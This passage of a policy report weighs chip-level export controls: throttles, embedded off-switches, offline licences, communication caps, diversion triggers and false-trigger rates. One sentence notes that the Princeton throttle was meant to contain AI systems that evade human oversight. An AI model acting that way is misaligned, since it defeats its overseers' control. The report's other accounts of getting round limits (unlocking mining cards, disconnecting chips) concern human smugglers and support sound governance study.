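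Reduced models have since become less important. Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 by December 2025, and the United States now considers exports of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but it has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

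### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has also sold GPUs with a throttle aimed at a single task. In early 2021 people were buying up its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid computer owners for doing large numbers of calculations. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the RTX 3060, due on 25 February, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. Nvidia also launched mining cards without display outputs, a fixed limit on gaming instead of mining.

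An Nvidia spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the card's driver (the software that lets a computer use it), its firmware and the silicon prevented anyone from removing the limiter. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported his comments.

The limiter first failed within a month, when Nvidia released a driver for software developers in March that lacked part of it and let some cards mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. The driver did not work on RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought Nvidia had probably set one or two fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, which would in turn require a newer driver.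 This is a form of rollback protection, but the cards already sold did not have it.

In May Nvidia extended the limiter to three more powerful models. According to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, it again applied only to newly made cards, which were labelled "Lite Hash Rate" so that customers knew what they were getting.

Miners then overcame the protection in stages. By August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash had raised limited cards to about 70 per cent of their full mining speed, TechPowerUp reported. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, NiceHash announced it could fully unlock some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Independent testers confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti.

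The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related cryptocurrency and found that the new driver raised its mining speed from 75 million to 103 million attempts a second.

This product is the closest of any sold so far to a throttle imposed on an unwilling owner. Miners had physical possession of the cards, earned money from any speed they regained and could share a successful method with others as software. A smuggler's customers would have similar advantages. The product also shows that a company can slow one kind of work on a mass-market GPU while leaving it usable for other work.

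The Nvidia case is weaker evidence about a throttle designed for export control. Much of Nvidia's limiter was in a driver on the owner's own computer, where miners could study and replace it. A throttle built entirely into the silicon would not have that weakness, although a mistake in genuine firmware could still disable it. On the other hand, Nvidia's limiter had to recognise only one well-known mining algorithm. AI programs vary far more and change constantly, so a throttle that depended on recognising them would be harder to make work.

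### Intel's paid features

Intel has sold server processors with some features locked until the customer pays. Its On Demand programme, which arrived with the fourth generation of Xeon processors in January 2023, covers features such as accelerators for encryption and data analysis. The circuits for these features are already in the processor. When a customer buys a feature, their software passes the processor a signed certificate. The processor checks the signature, and the feature becomes available after a restart. Intel had tried the idea in 2010 with a $50 upgrade for a cheap desktop processor.

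A locked accelerator is closest to a throttle with a single step. It is not a fixed limit, because a signature can unlock it, or an off-switch for the whole chip, because the main processor works whether or not the accelerator is locked. The programme shows that a manufacturer can ship a finished chip with part of its capability locked and unlock that part later with a signed permission, without touching the hardware.

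But Intel's customers chose the arrangement. A company that bypassed the lock would save a fee and risk its relationship with a major supplier, while the user of a smuggled AI chip would gain the use of the whole chip and has no such relationship to lose. CNAS noted in 2024 that some commercial products already used hardware licences, but that companies don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Intel's system also adds features to a processor that already works, whereas an export control would have to keep withholding something the owner needs.

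### Off-switches embedded throughout a chip

A single lock gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small, independent off-switches into each AI chip instead. Each switch, which Petrie calls a security block, controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

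1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls is blocked.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation again.

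The chip stops by default because a remote "off" signal might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie argues that this design reverses an attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness, because the attacker would have to bypass thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. How well this works depends on where the blocks are placed. GPUs can operate with some parts disabled. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing units enabled. If each block controlled only one unit, an attacker who bypassed half of them might get a chip that ran at half speed. Blocks on shared data routes would be harder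 to avoid, and Petrie wants auditors to check that every route through the chip passes through several blocks.

The same redundancy creates a risk for lawful owners. If a chip needed all 10,000 blocks to work and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, only about 37 per cent of chips would work (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). To keep 99 per cent of chips working, each block's chance of being faulty would have to be about one in a million. Manufacturers could test for faulty blocks and disable the units those blocks control, as they already do with other defects. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use but expects normal chip-design methods to control the problem. A design error would be worse than a random defect because it would affect every chip.

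The proposal also assumes that a leading chip designer will agree to add the blocks and can place them where they won't slow critical circuits. It further assumes that the factory will build exactly what the designer drew, so Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. The public key used to check licences would be part of the circuit pattern, which protects it from tampering after manufacture. But Petrie also recommends different keys for different batches, to limit the damage if someone steals one, and each change of key means changing the expensive masks used to print the pattern.

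Other designs would concentrate control in one place. Petrie and Aarne note that AI chips often already contain small programmable processors that manage the chip and have direct access to its internal state. Ansari compares the embedded blocks with two alternatives. A separate processor in a protected enclosure would be easier to shield, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip's communication. Adapting the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips would be the cheapest option but the weakest, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

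*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a commercial objection to putting these security features on the main chip, which is that improving them could mean delaying the whole product or changing its supply chain. The paper therefore considers separate devices for verifying how chips are used. A separate device is less useful as an off-switch, because the owner could unplug it and keep using the chip, unless the chip were built not to run without it.

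Petrie reports no prototype of the embedded blocks, so their size and security remain estimates from a design on paper.

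## How a running AI chip could be slowed

A language model's speed depends mainly on the chip's processing power when it reads a prompt and on memory bandwidth when it generates a reply, so a control that greatly slows one task may barely affect the other. The H20, for example, can generate replies faster than the H100 despite its much weaker processors, because it has more memory bandwidth. A throttle meant to make smuggled chips unattractive therefore has to slow both tasks.

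### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They respond to a prompt in two phases. In **prefill**, the model processes the whole prompt at once, saves intermediate results for every token and produces the first token of its reply. In **decode**, it generates the rest one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

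Prefill and decode both multiply tokens by the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. They differ in how many times the chip uses each weight per fetch from memory. With a 4,096-token prompt, prefill uses each weight 4,096 times. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, decode for a single user uses each weight once and has to fetch it again for the next token. Operators can increase the number of uses per fetch by generating replies for many users together, but a batch of 128 users still gives only 128.

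Each use of a weight takes two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, and a weight in the common 16-bit format occupies two bytes. The prefill example therefore does about 4,096 calculations per byte of weights, and the 128-user decode example does about 128. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, needs roughly 150 to 200 calculations per byte to keep its processors busy. Prefill is well above that range, so computing power limits its speed, while decode is below it, so the processors spend some of their time waiting for data.

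Prefill slows down if the chip cannot keep reusable data close to its processors or deliver it quickly enough. Decode reuses little data, so it depends less on keeping data nearby, but it slows down when each fetch takes longer.

### The Princeton study

Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, published designs in July 2026 for circuits that would exploit these differences. They tested the designs in AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle, set up to resemble an A100. The tests used calculations from three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For detailed analysis, they chose one large matrix multiplication to represent each phase, with 4,096 tokens for prefill and 128 for decode. They ran both with Nvidia's highly optimised code, so an owner could not easily recover the lost speed by writing better software.

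Data reaches an A100's processing cores in stages. Memory stacks beside the main die hold the weights. All the cores use a cache on the die that keeps copies of recently used data. A network on the chip carries data from the cache to the cores. Each core has a small, very fast working store called shared memory.

The researchers tried ten ways of restricting this supply. They reduced each resource in steps to one eighth of normal, or raised delays to eight times normal. They selected four controls, and the table shows the results at the strongest restriction. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

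| Control | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| Lower cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

The throttle shrinks the cache by closing some of its slots to new data. The cache has many groups of 16 slots, and each piece of data can go into only one group. The deepest setting leaves two slots open in each group. The cache then often no longer holds the data that prefill reuses, so prefill has to fetch it from memory again. Intel processors already have a similar feature, which reserves parts of a cache for high-priority programs. The researchers also tried removing whole groups, but performance did not fall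 steadily as they removed more.

The cache delay uses a small buffer in front of each of the cache's 40 sections, or banks, to hold every request for a set number of extra cycles. The chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits during prefill, but few during decode, so there the delay translates almost directly into lost speed.

A rate limiter controls cache bandwidth. A counter issues a credit every few cycles, and the cache needs a credit to send each reply. Computer networks use similar schemes to smooth traffic.

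The last control restricts access to shared memory, which has 32 banks that normally can each serve one request per cycle. The throttle makes groups of banks take turns, so at the deepest setting only four requests get through per cycle. This needs some extra logic but no new storage.

The four controls together add 26,200 flip-flops. Even at a generous 40 transistors each, that is about one million of the A100's 54 billion transistors. This excludes other logic and the circuits that would check whether an order to throttle was genuine. One of Petrie's signature-checking blocks would add little, but thousands of them would need many more transistors than the throttle itself.

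Each control can change its setting in one cycle, though the effect takes longer to settle. The smaller cache takes the longest because data already in the closed slots stays usable until something replaces it. It settles in 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz. (The study gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error.) The researchers could not measure the cache delay in the same way, because the simulated chip kept issuing instructions at a similar rate and the lost time appeared at the end of the calculation. These settling times matter little for export enforcement, where even an hour's delay would be acceptable.

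### Why not just lower the clock speed?

GPUs already vary their clock speeds to save power, and slowing the clocks can also throttle a chip. In the simulation, cutting the clock of the on-chip network to one eighth reduced prefill performance by 87 per cent and decode performance by 59 per cent. The same cut to the memory clock reduced them by 60 and 68 per cent respectively, and the same cut to the cache clock by 70 and 30 per cent.

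Ma and Forzani wanted to restrain an AI model while other programs continued to run. Reducing the clock speed affects everything running on the chip, so they kept it only as a possible coarse backup. They tested how selective their four controls were by running six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than the AI work. The shared-memory control did too, except for one physics-style simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off processing cores, which they tested for comparison, slowed nearly everything.

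Sparing non-AI programs is less valuable in export enforcement, because nobody needs to protect them on a smuggled chip and a lawful data centre throttled by mistake may run little except AI. Clock reduction also has an advantage over the chosen controls, since the network and memory clocks were the only two of the ten resources whose reduction cut performance by more than half in both phases. However, firmware normally manages clock speeds, so designers would have to put the export limit where altered or faulty firmware could not override it.

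### Combining the controls

If two controls each halve performance and their effects are independent, using both would leave a quarter of it. Most pairs the researchers tested left more than that, because once one shortage limits the work, a second adds little. A few pairs left less. For example, a smaller cache sends more requests to memory, so slowing the memory as well reduced prefill performance disproportionately. For decode, a slower memory clock and a narrower memory connection reinforced each other. All these stronger pairs include a memory control from outside the chosen four.

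For a smuggled chip, the more useful combination is probably the smaller cache with the longer cache delay, because each slows the phase that the other barely affects. If their effects multiply, the chip keeps about 19 per cent of its speed (0.20 × 0.97) in each phase.

Combining the cache delay with a reduced cache would also block an easy workaround. When the researchers varied the number of tokens that the chip processed together, the cache delay worked best on small batches and the other three controls worked best on large ones, with the changeover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator who faced only the cache delay could therefore recover some speed by serving more users at once, if the chips had enough memory for all the users' conversations. Reducing the cache as well would slow those larger batches.

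### What 10,000 throttled chips could still do

If a throttle removes 80 per cent of performance in both phases, 10,000 smuggled chips do at most the work of 2,000 unthrottled ones. The owner still has to house, cool and connect all 10,000, so they would be worth less than 2,000 unthrottled chips.

A control that affects only prefill achieves much less. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for one day of running its models in February 2025. Each of DeepSeek's H800 servers read about 73,700 tokens a second during prefill or wrote about 14,800 a second during decode. At those speeds, the day's 608 billion input tokens took about 8.2 million server-seconds and its 168 billion output tokens took about 11.4 million, so prefill accounted for 42 per cent of the working time.

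Let *p* be prefill's share of the time and *s* the fraction of its speed that remains under the throttle. The fraction of the original work that the chips can still do is

1 / (*p*/*s* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.2, the result is 0.37, so the 10,000 chips do the work of about 3,700 unthrottled ones. The throttle has less effect when models write more. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, spend a larger share of their time on decode. If prefill took 20 per cent of the time, the same throttle would leave the equivalent of about 5,600 chips.

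The owner could do better still by running prefill and decode on different machines. *HyPAIC* (2026) describes this as common in data centres with several clusters of AI chips. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). A company with some unthrottled chips could use those for prefill and put all its smuggled chips on decode, where they would run at full speed. On DeepSeek's figures, a company with 10,000 smuggled chips would need about 7,300 unthrottled chips of similar speed to keep them supplied and avoid the prefill throttle entirely.

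Only one of the four chosen controls, the cache delay, slows decode by more than a fifth. An export throttle would therefore need the cache delay or a replacement, such as a slower memory clock.

### From a simulation to a smuggled chip

Nobody has yet shown these losses on a physical chip with the new circuits. The researchers used a real A100 to check which calculations were representative, but they simulated all the throttling. They estimated the effect on whole models by adding up simulated times for the main calculations, and the overall pattern matched their two chosen examples.

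The A100 is also three generations behind Nvidia's Rubin R100, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Based on the paper's figures, the R100's memory stacks have about seven times the combined bandwidth of the A100's. Ma and Forzani expect the same general approach to work on newer GPUs, which still depend on caches and shared memory, but acknowledge that the size of each effect and the ranking of the controls may change. A manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on its own design before a government could set a required percentage.

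The tests cover inference (running trained models), not training. The prefill controls would probably slow training too, since Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training in that both process many tokens together. But training also involves steps that prefill lacks, such as calculating how to adjust each weight, so controls that cut prefill performance by 80 per cent may not cut training performance by as much.

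Ma and Forzani designed the throttle to contain AI systems that misbehave, for example by evading human oversight. An AI that lost most of its speed would either act more slowly, giving people time to investigate, or have to switch to a weaker model. They count either outcome as a success, but for export control, a switch to a weaker model is only a partial success because that model can still be commercially or militarily useful.

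They also argue that software cannot get around the limits, because the code they tested already adapts to the resources available, which leaves little room for further gains. This is plausible for the same model on the same chip, but an owner with enough engineers can also change the model, much as DeepSeek designed its training around the H800's slow link between chips.

The study's scenario differs from smuggling mainly in the assumed attacker. The study allows for a person with physical access to the chip, but assumes that neither that person nor the AI can alter the hardware inside it. Because no software can reach the controls, this assumption provides most of the protection against an AI that exists only as software. A smuggler's customer, however, has the chip on a bench and may have laboratory equipment.

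Each throttling circuit receives a signal that sets how much to reduce performance. If one signal served the whole chip, an attacker who could hold it at the full-speed setting would defeat every circuit at once, without having to remove them one by one. The throttle therefore depends on anti-tamper protection for the circuits, the signal and whatever decides when to send it. The researchers' estimate of a low cost covers only the throttling circuits.

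### Limiting communication between chips

Other proposals would leave each chip at full speed but restrict how many can work together. This would affect large training runs most, because they usually have groups of chips process different data and then combine their updates to the model, often every few seconds. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips, so it can often stay within one group.

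O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, called a "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises a group of chips, or pod, to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The limit is fixed, so it also applies to lawful buyers. Replacing a broken chip is awkward too, because the rest of the pod would have to accept the new one.

The second version is an adjustable cap. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to and refuses connections beyond a set number, which only a regulator or another trusted authority can change. Encryption could enforce the limit, since a chip without the right key could not read the other chip's data. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to a server's main processor, but it would probably need more hardware to encrypt its fast links to other GPUs.

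The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes fixed sets of chips and limits on bandwidth for exported chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests grouping chips into pods of, say, 128. Operators could create the pods with special networking equipment, while inspectors and cameras checked that nobody changed the connections. This approach would work with existing chips, but only in a data centre that admits inspectors. It could also hamper permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

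The right limit is hard to choose. Ansari mentions a proposal to hold communication outside a pod below 1 gigabyte a second, and notes that nobody has published an analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training without harming other large-scale computing. The effect also depends on whether the limit applies to the whole pod or to each chip. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, produces about 810 gigabytes of updates at two bytes per weight. Sending them once would take more than 13 minutes if the whole pod were limited to 1 gigabyte a second, but about six seconds if each of its 128 chips could send that much.

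Developers can also train with much less communication. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a compressed update with the others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modelled a developer with small sites, each with the computing power of 16 H100s, joined by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, which carry one eightieth of the proposed 1 gigabyte a second. In that model, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4, needed 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of training in one place.

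Rahman concludes that caps on internet bandwidth would probably fail, although in the model a limit of 10 megabits a second raised the hardware cost to $2.8 billion. Developers could easily buy faster connections. A cap inside the chip would be harder to get around as long as its anti-tamper protection held, but it would have to be so strict that lawful customers could hardly use the chips outside their pods.

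These numbers come from a simulator that extrapolates well beyond existing experiments. The largest published DiLoCo run used about one twentieth as many calculations, and the simulator's main efficiency estimates come from much smaller models. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also finds that splitting a run between sites usually requires little extra computation, but it uses the same simulator, so it is not independent confirmation.

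O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around a communication limit by compromising only a few chips, which would carry combined updates between pods whose other chips remained intact. Data could also travel through the servers' main processors instead of the GPUs' own links, though more slowly. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, the lowest of his four grades of feasibility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes their long-term value as increasingly doubtful because training methods are changing so quickly.

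## How a chip would know it had been diverted

A throttle needs a trigger, which is the event or missing approval that makes it act. A good trigger is hard to find because diversion is a legal fact that a chip cannot measure. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), Cotton's original bill, would have the Commerce Department study ways to change how covered chips work if they "have been illicitly acquired", but it does not define that phrase. Whether someone acquired a chip illicitly depends on what the export authorisation allowed, who the buyer really was and what the seller knew, and none of these affects anything inside the chip.

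A chip can detect only signals that often accompany diversion, and each of them will sometimes mislead. If an approved company in Malaysia sells a rack of servers to an unapproved firm that rents space in the same building, the sale may well be illegal, but the chips stay where they are and nobody opens them. If the company sends a faulty server abroad for a repair that the government has authorised, it breaks no rule, but the chips lose power, cross a border and may have their covers removed.

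Waiting for investigators to confirm that a chip was diverted would take too long. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 case in which federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia GPUs to China. The alleged exports began in October 2022, so a chip from the first shipment could have run for almost three years before anyone was charged.

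In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) separate three things a government might want to verify: where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. A chip can help most with location. To establish who really controls a company, someone has to examine documents and visit premises, and Avellar and Grunewald consider the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters and accredited auditors for this work.

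### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who decides | Is a network needed? | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired licence | The licence issuer, at each renewal | No, someone can carry the licence in by hand | The chip slows or stops when its allowance runs out |
| Signed revocation order | An official with the power to issue one | Usually, since the order has to reach the chip | The chip keeps running |
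| Failed location check | A regulator, who sets the pass mark in advance | Yes, for every check | Depends on the design |
| Tamper alarm | The designer, who sets the sensors' thresholds | No | The chip keeps running unless its own sensors detect interference |
| Listed serial number | Whoever maintains the list | Usually, since updates have to reach the chip or someone it depends on | The chip keeps running under the old list |

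A revocation order is the most direct trigger, but also the easiest to block. Ma and Forzani leave the choice of trigger open, because their throttle would work with any of them. They require the chip to check cryptographically that an outside order is genuine, and warn that an attacker may try to intercept or block it. A signature prevents forgery, but an owner can still block the order by disconnecting the chip from the network. Revocation would therefore work mainly on owners who stay connected, such as the operator of a data centre that has lost its approval.

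A list of missing chips has the same weakness. The Senate bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would both let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Such a record could help a licence issuer or repair centre turn away a missing chip. Mobile networks can block stolen phones in a similar way, but a smuggled GPU can train models without a network, whereas a phone is of little use without one. The list would also have to identify chips cryptographically, because a smuggler can change a printed serial number.

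A location check is closer to what the government wants to know, but a late reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. Treating every doubtful reply as a sign of diversion is reasonable for choosing which data centres to inspect, but much harsher if the chip slows down automatically. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false positives as an open research question.

A tamper alarm needs no outside contact, but smuggling an unopened server will not set it off.

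A chip that runs on an expiring licence does not have to detect diversion itself. It only has to count its own use and check a signature, while a person or organisation elsewhere decides whether to renew the licence.

### Offline licensing, step by step

An offline licence is a signed digital permission that lets a chip do a set amount of work without a constant network connection. It is separate from the legal licence to export the chip. CNAS had already proposed digital licences of this kind when Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update:

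1. **Identity.** Each chip has a unique number that its owner can read but not change. The owner sends the numbers to a regulator, perhaps with details of where the chips are and what they are for.
2. **Licence.** If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
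3. **Checking.** After secure boot, the chip looks for an unused licence in its memory. The chip number must match, the signature must be genuine, the allowance must be plausible and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. **Counting.** The chip permanently records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the same file again, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
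5. **Renewal or refusal.** At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no further calculations until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about eight days at the A100's clock speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences whose expiry leaves a chip running at reduced capacity instead of shutting it off.

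Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. A licence that expired on a calendar date would need a clock that the owner could not turn back. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the parts that time-dependent rules would require. A use counter does not need such a clock, but a chip stored for a year keeps its unused licences.

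Petrie's design discards the rest of a partly used licence when the chip loses power. This happens to work against smugglers, who have to unplug a server to move it. The chip would arrive in China with only its unused licences. An owner might stockpile these, so Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators could demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

### What existing chips could support

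Petrie identified three essential features: verified firmware, rollback protection and memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's public description of the H100 includes the first two, and Petrie inferred the third because rollback protection has to store its minimum version number somewhere secure. On that basis, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. The work would probably be simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, since the chip would not have to recognise what kind of program it was running.

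Memory might be the tightest constraint. Petrie proposed recording used licences in spare one-time fuses, but guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds left. With 100 fuses and a five-year working life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Every restart would waste part of a licence and use another fuse, so a chip that needed frequent maintenance could run out early. Longer licences would solve this, but would also let a smuggler use the chip for longer on each one.

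An update also has to reach the chip. Manufacturers could install it on new chips before sale. For chips already abroad, Petrie suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade a company to update smuggled H100s that have no warranty.

Petrie's later proposal for embedded off-switches changes several of these parts. Every circuit needs a licence for a fresh random number, so the chip no longer has to keep a permanent record of used licences, and nobody can stockpile them. Each restart also resets the chip's allowance to zero, so a stolen chip arrives with none.

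The new design creates far more work for the issuer. In one of Petrie's calculations, the issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day for a million chips, because each chip has 1,000 circuits and each circuit uses two licences a day.

Even with these changes, licensing alone cannot detect diversion. A front company in Malaysia could send its chips to China, keep applying for licences for them, and forward the licence files by email. The chips would accept the licences, which would be genuine even though the applications were false. The regulator therefore needs separate evidence from inspections or location checks. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an automatic link between licensing and location checks, in which a chip receives a short licence, which they call a lease, only after it passes a location check.

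### When no message arrives

A mechanism **fails open** if a chip keeps running when the expected messages stop arriving, and **fails closed** if the chip then slows or stops. The choice matters most for owners who keep their chips offline, including smugglers and some of the most security-conscious customers.

A Japanese company might keep 10,000 chips in a data centre with no outside connection so that hackers cannot steal its models. A smuggler's customer in China might disconnect another 10,000 to avoid a revocation order. Neither group of chips receives network messages, so the absence of messages cannot distinguish one owner from the other. A mechanism that fails open would let both owners keep using their chips, while one that fails closed would disable the chips of both.

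Offline licensing fails closed, but the Japanese company could still renew its licences. Its staff could send the chip numbers from another computer and carry the licences into the building on a storage device. Petrie suggested making the request by email or through a web portal, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licences on physical media and renewals handled by people. The smuggler's customer could do the same only by finding someone who could still obtain valid licences.

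Longer licences require fewer deliveries but let a stolen chip run for longer. With licences for 30 days of continuous use, the company's staff would make about 12 deliveries a year. A stolen chip that lost its current allowance but carried three unused licences could run for another 90 days. Daily licences would reduce that to three days, but the Japanese company would need a delivery every day.

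Fresh random numbers remove the stored licences but make an isolated site harder to run. After a power cut, every chip would have an allowance of zero, and staff would have to take new requests out and bring licences back before any chip could work. Petrie also acknowledges that sending the numbers out may worry isolated data centres. The amount of data is small, about 10 kilobytes in Petrie's estimate, though a chip with 10,000 circuits and 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes. But random numbers look much like encrypted data, so a guard checking the outgoing file could not easily rule out that it contained something secret.

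Failing closed also makes every owner depend on the issuer. A cyberattack on the licensing service, a broken connection or a long dispute within the government could stop renewals for customers who had done nothing wrong. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication, and satellite links or couriers as a backup. The issuer would also need copies of its signing key in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

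In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that if an international agreement required several countries to renew an approval together, a disagreement could lock every device at once. They propose extending existing approvals while the dispute continues. An American issuer could adopt a similar rule for its own failures, if it could still sign and deliver the extensions.

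### How often lawful chips would trigger by mistake

In a training run that keeps thousands of chips in step, even a very rare error can interrupt the job. Let *q* be the chance that a lawful chip triggers by mistake in a given month, and *n* the number of chips. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a job that needs 10,000 chips. The rates are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

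| Monthly false-trigger rate per chip | Average false triggers a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | 0.01 | 1% |

A rate of 0.1 per cent would interrupt the job about every three days. The operator could treat this much like ordinary hardware failure, by saving progress regularly and keeping spare chips ready. The interruptions would still be an expensive addition to the failures a large cluster already has.

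Mistakes that affect every chip together are rarer but much more damaging. A faulty update, a failed licensing server or a wrong entry for a whole shipment could stop all 10,000 at once. If each chip's 0.1 per cent monthly risk came entirely from such mistakes, the data centre would shut down completely about once in 83 years. Across 100 such data centres, one would shut down roughly every ten months. Spare chips in the same building would not help.

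Rajaraman and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a location check that uses a 5G radio inside the chip's package. Because network delays vary, they set a time limit that about one legitimate reply in 1,000 would miss. An earlier design, PowerCATS, permanently erases a chip's key after a failed check. Under that rule, 11 of 20 legitimate chips locked within 1,000 checks, close to the 12 or 13 predicted by the formula above.

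They replaced the permanent lock with leases. A chip that misses a check stops when its current lease expires and resumes when it next passes a check. No undiverted chip in their test stopped for more than one check. A separate rule flags a chip that misses at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If an undiverted chip's misses are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging it is about one in a million per 1,000 checks. The rule caught all 20 simulated chips whose replies travelled through an extra 100 kilometres of fibre, but only 14 of 20 at 50 kilometres.

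These results are encouraging for a single chip, but a one-check lease would be useless for a job that needs 10,000 chips, because about ten would miss each check and some part of the job would nearly always be stopped. The lease has to last longer. If checks are hourly and a chip stops only after three misses in a row, the whole job has about a 0.7 per cent chance of an interruption in a month, since the chance of three independent misses is one in a billion. If a chip stopped after two misses, an interruption would be almost certain.

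Both calculations are valid only if the misses are independent. If a network fault lasted nine hours, every chip at the site would miss nine hourly checks and the rule would flag them all. The simulation could not test this because it placed each chip alone in its own radio cell. Rajaraman and colleagues also caution that 20 runs cannot establish the false-alarm rate of a working system. The length of a lease would probably have to depend on how long outages last, not on random delays.

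### Warnings, appeals and gradual slowdown

Even a fairly accurate trigger could slow more lawful chips than smuggled ones, because most exported chips reach their approved owners. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are smuggled and that a trigger slows 900 of them. If it also slows 0.1 per cent of the lawful chips each month, it would make nearly 1,200 mistakes in a year, which is more than half of its actions. If that monthly error rate were one in a million, it would make about one mistake a year.

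A grace period gives the owner time to find the fault before the chip slows. Similarly, the House amendment would let the Commerce Department require a report if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden destination after "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. A chip could count its grace period in clock cycles, but the count would have to survive a restart. Otherwise a smuggler could get another grace period by switching the chip off and on.

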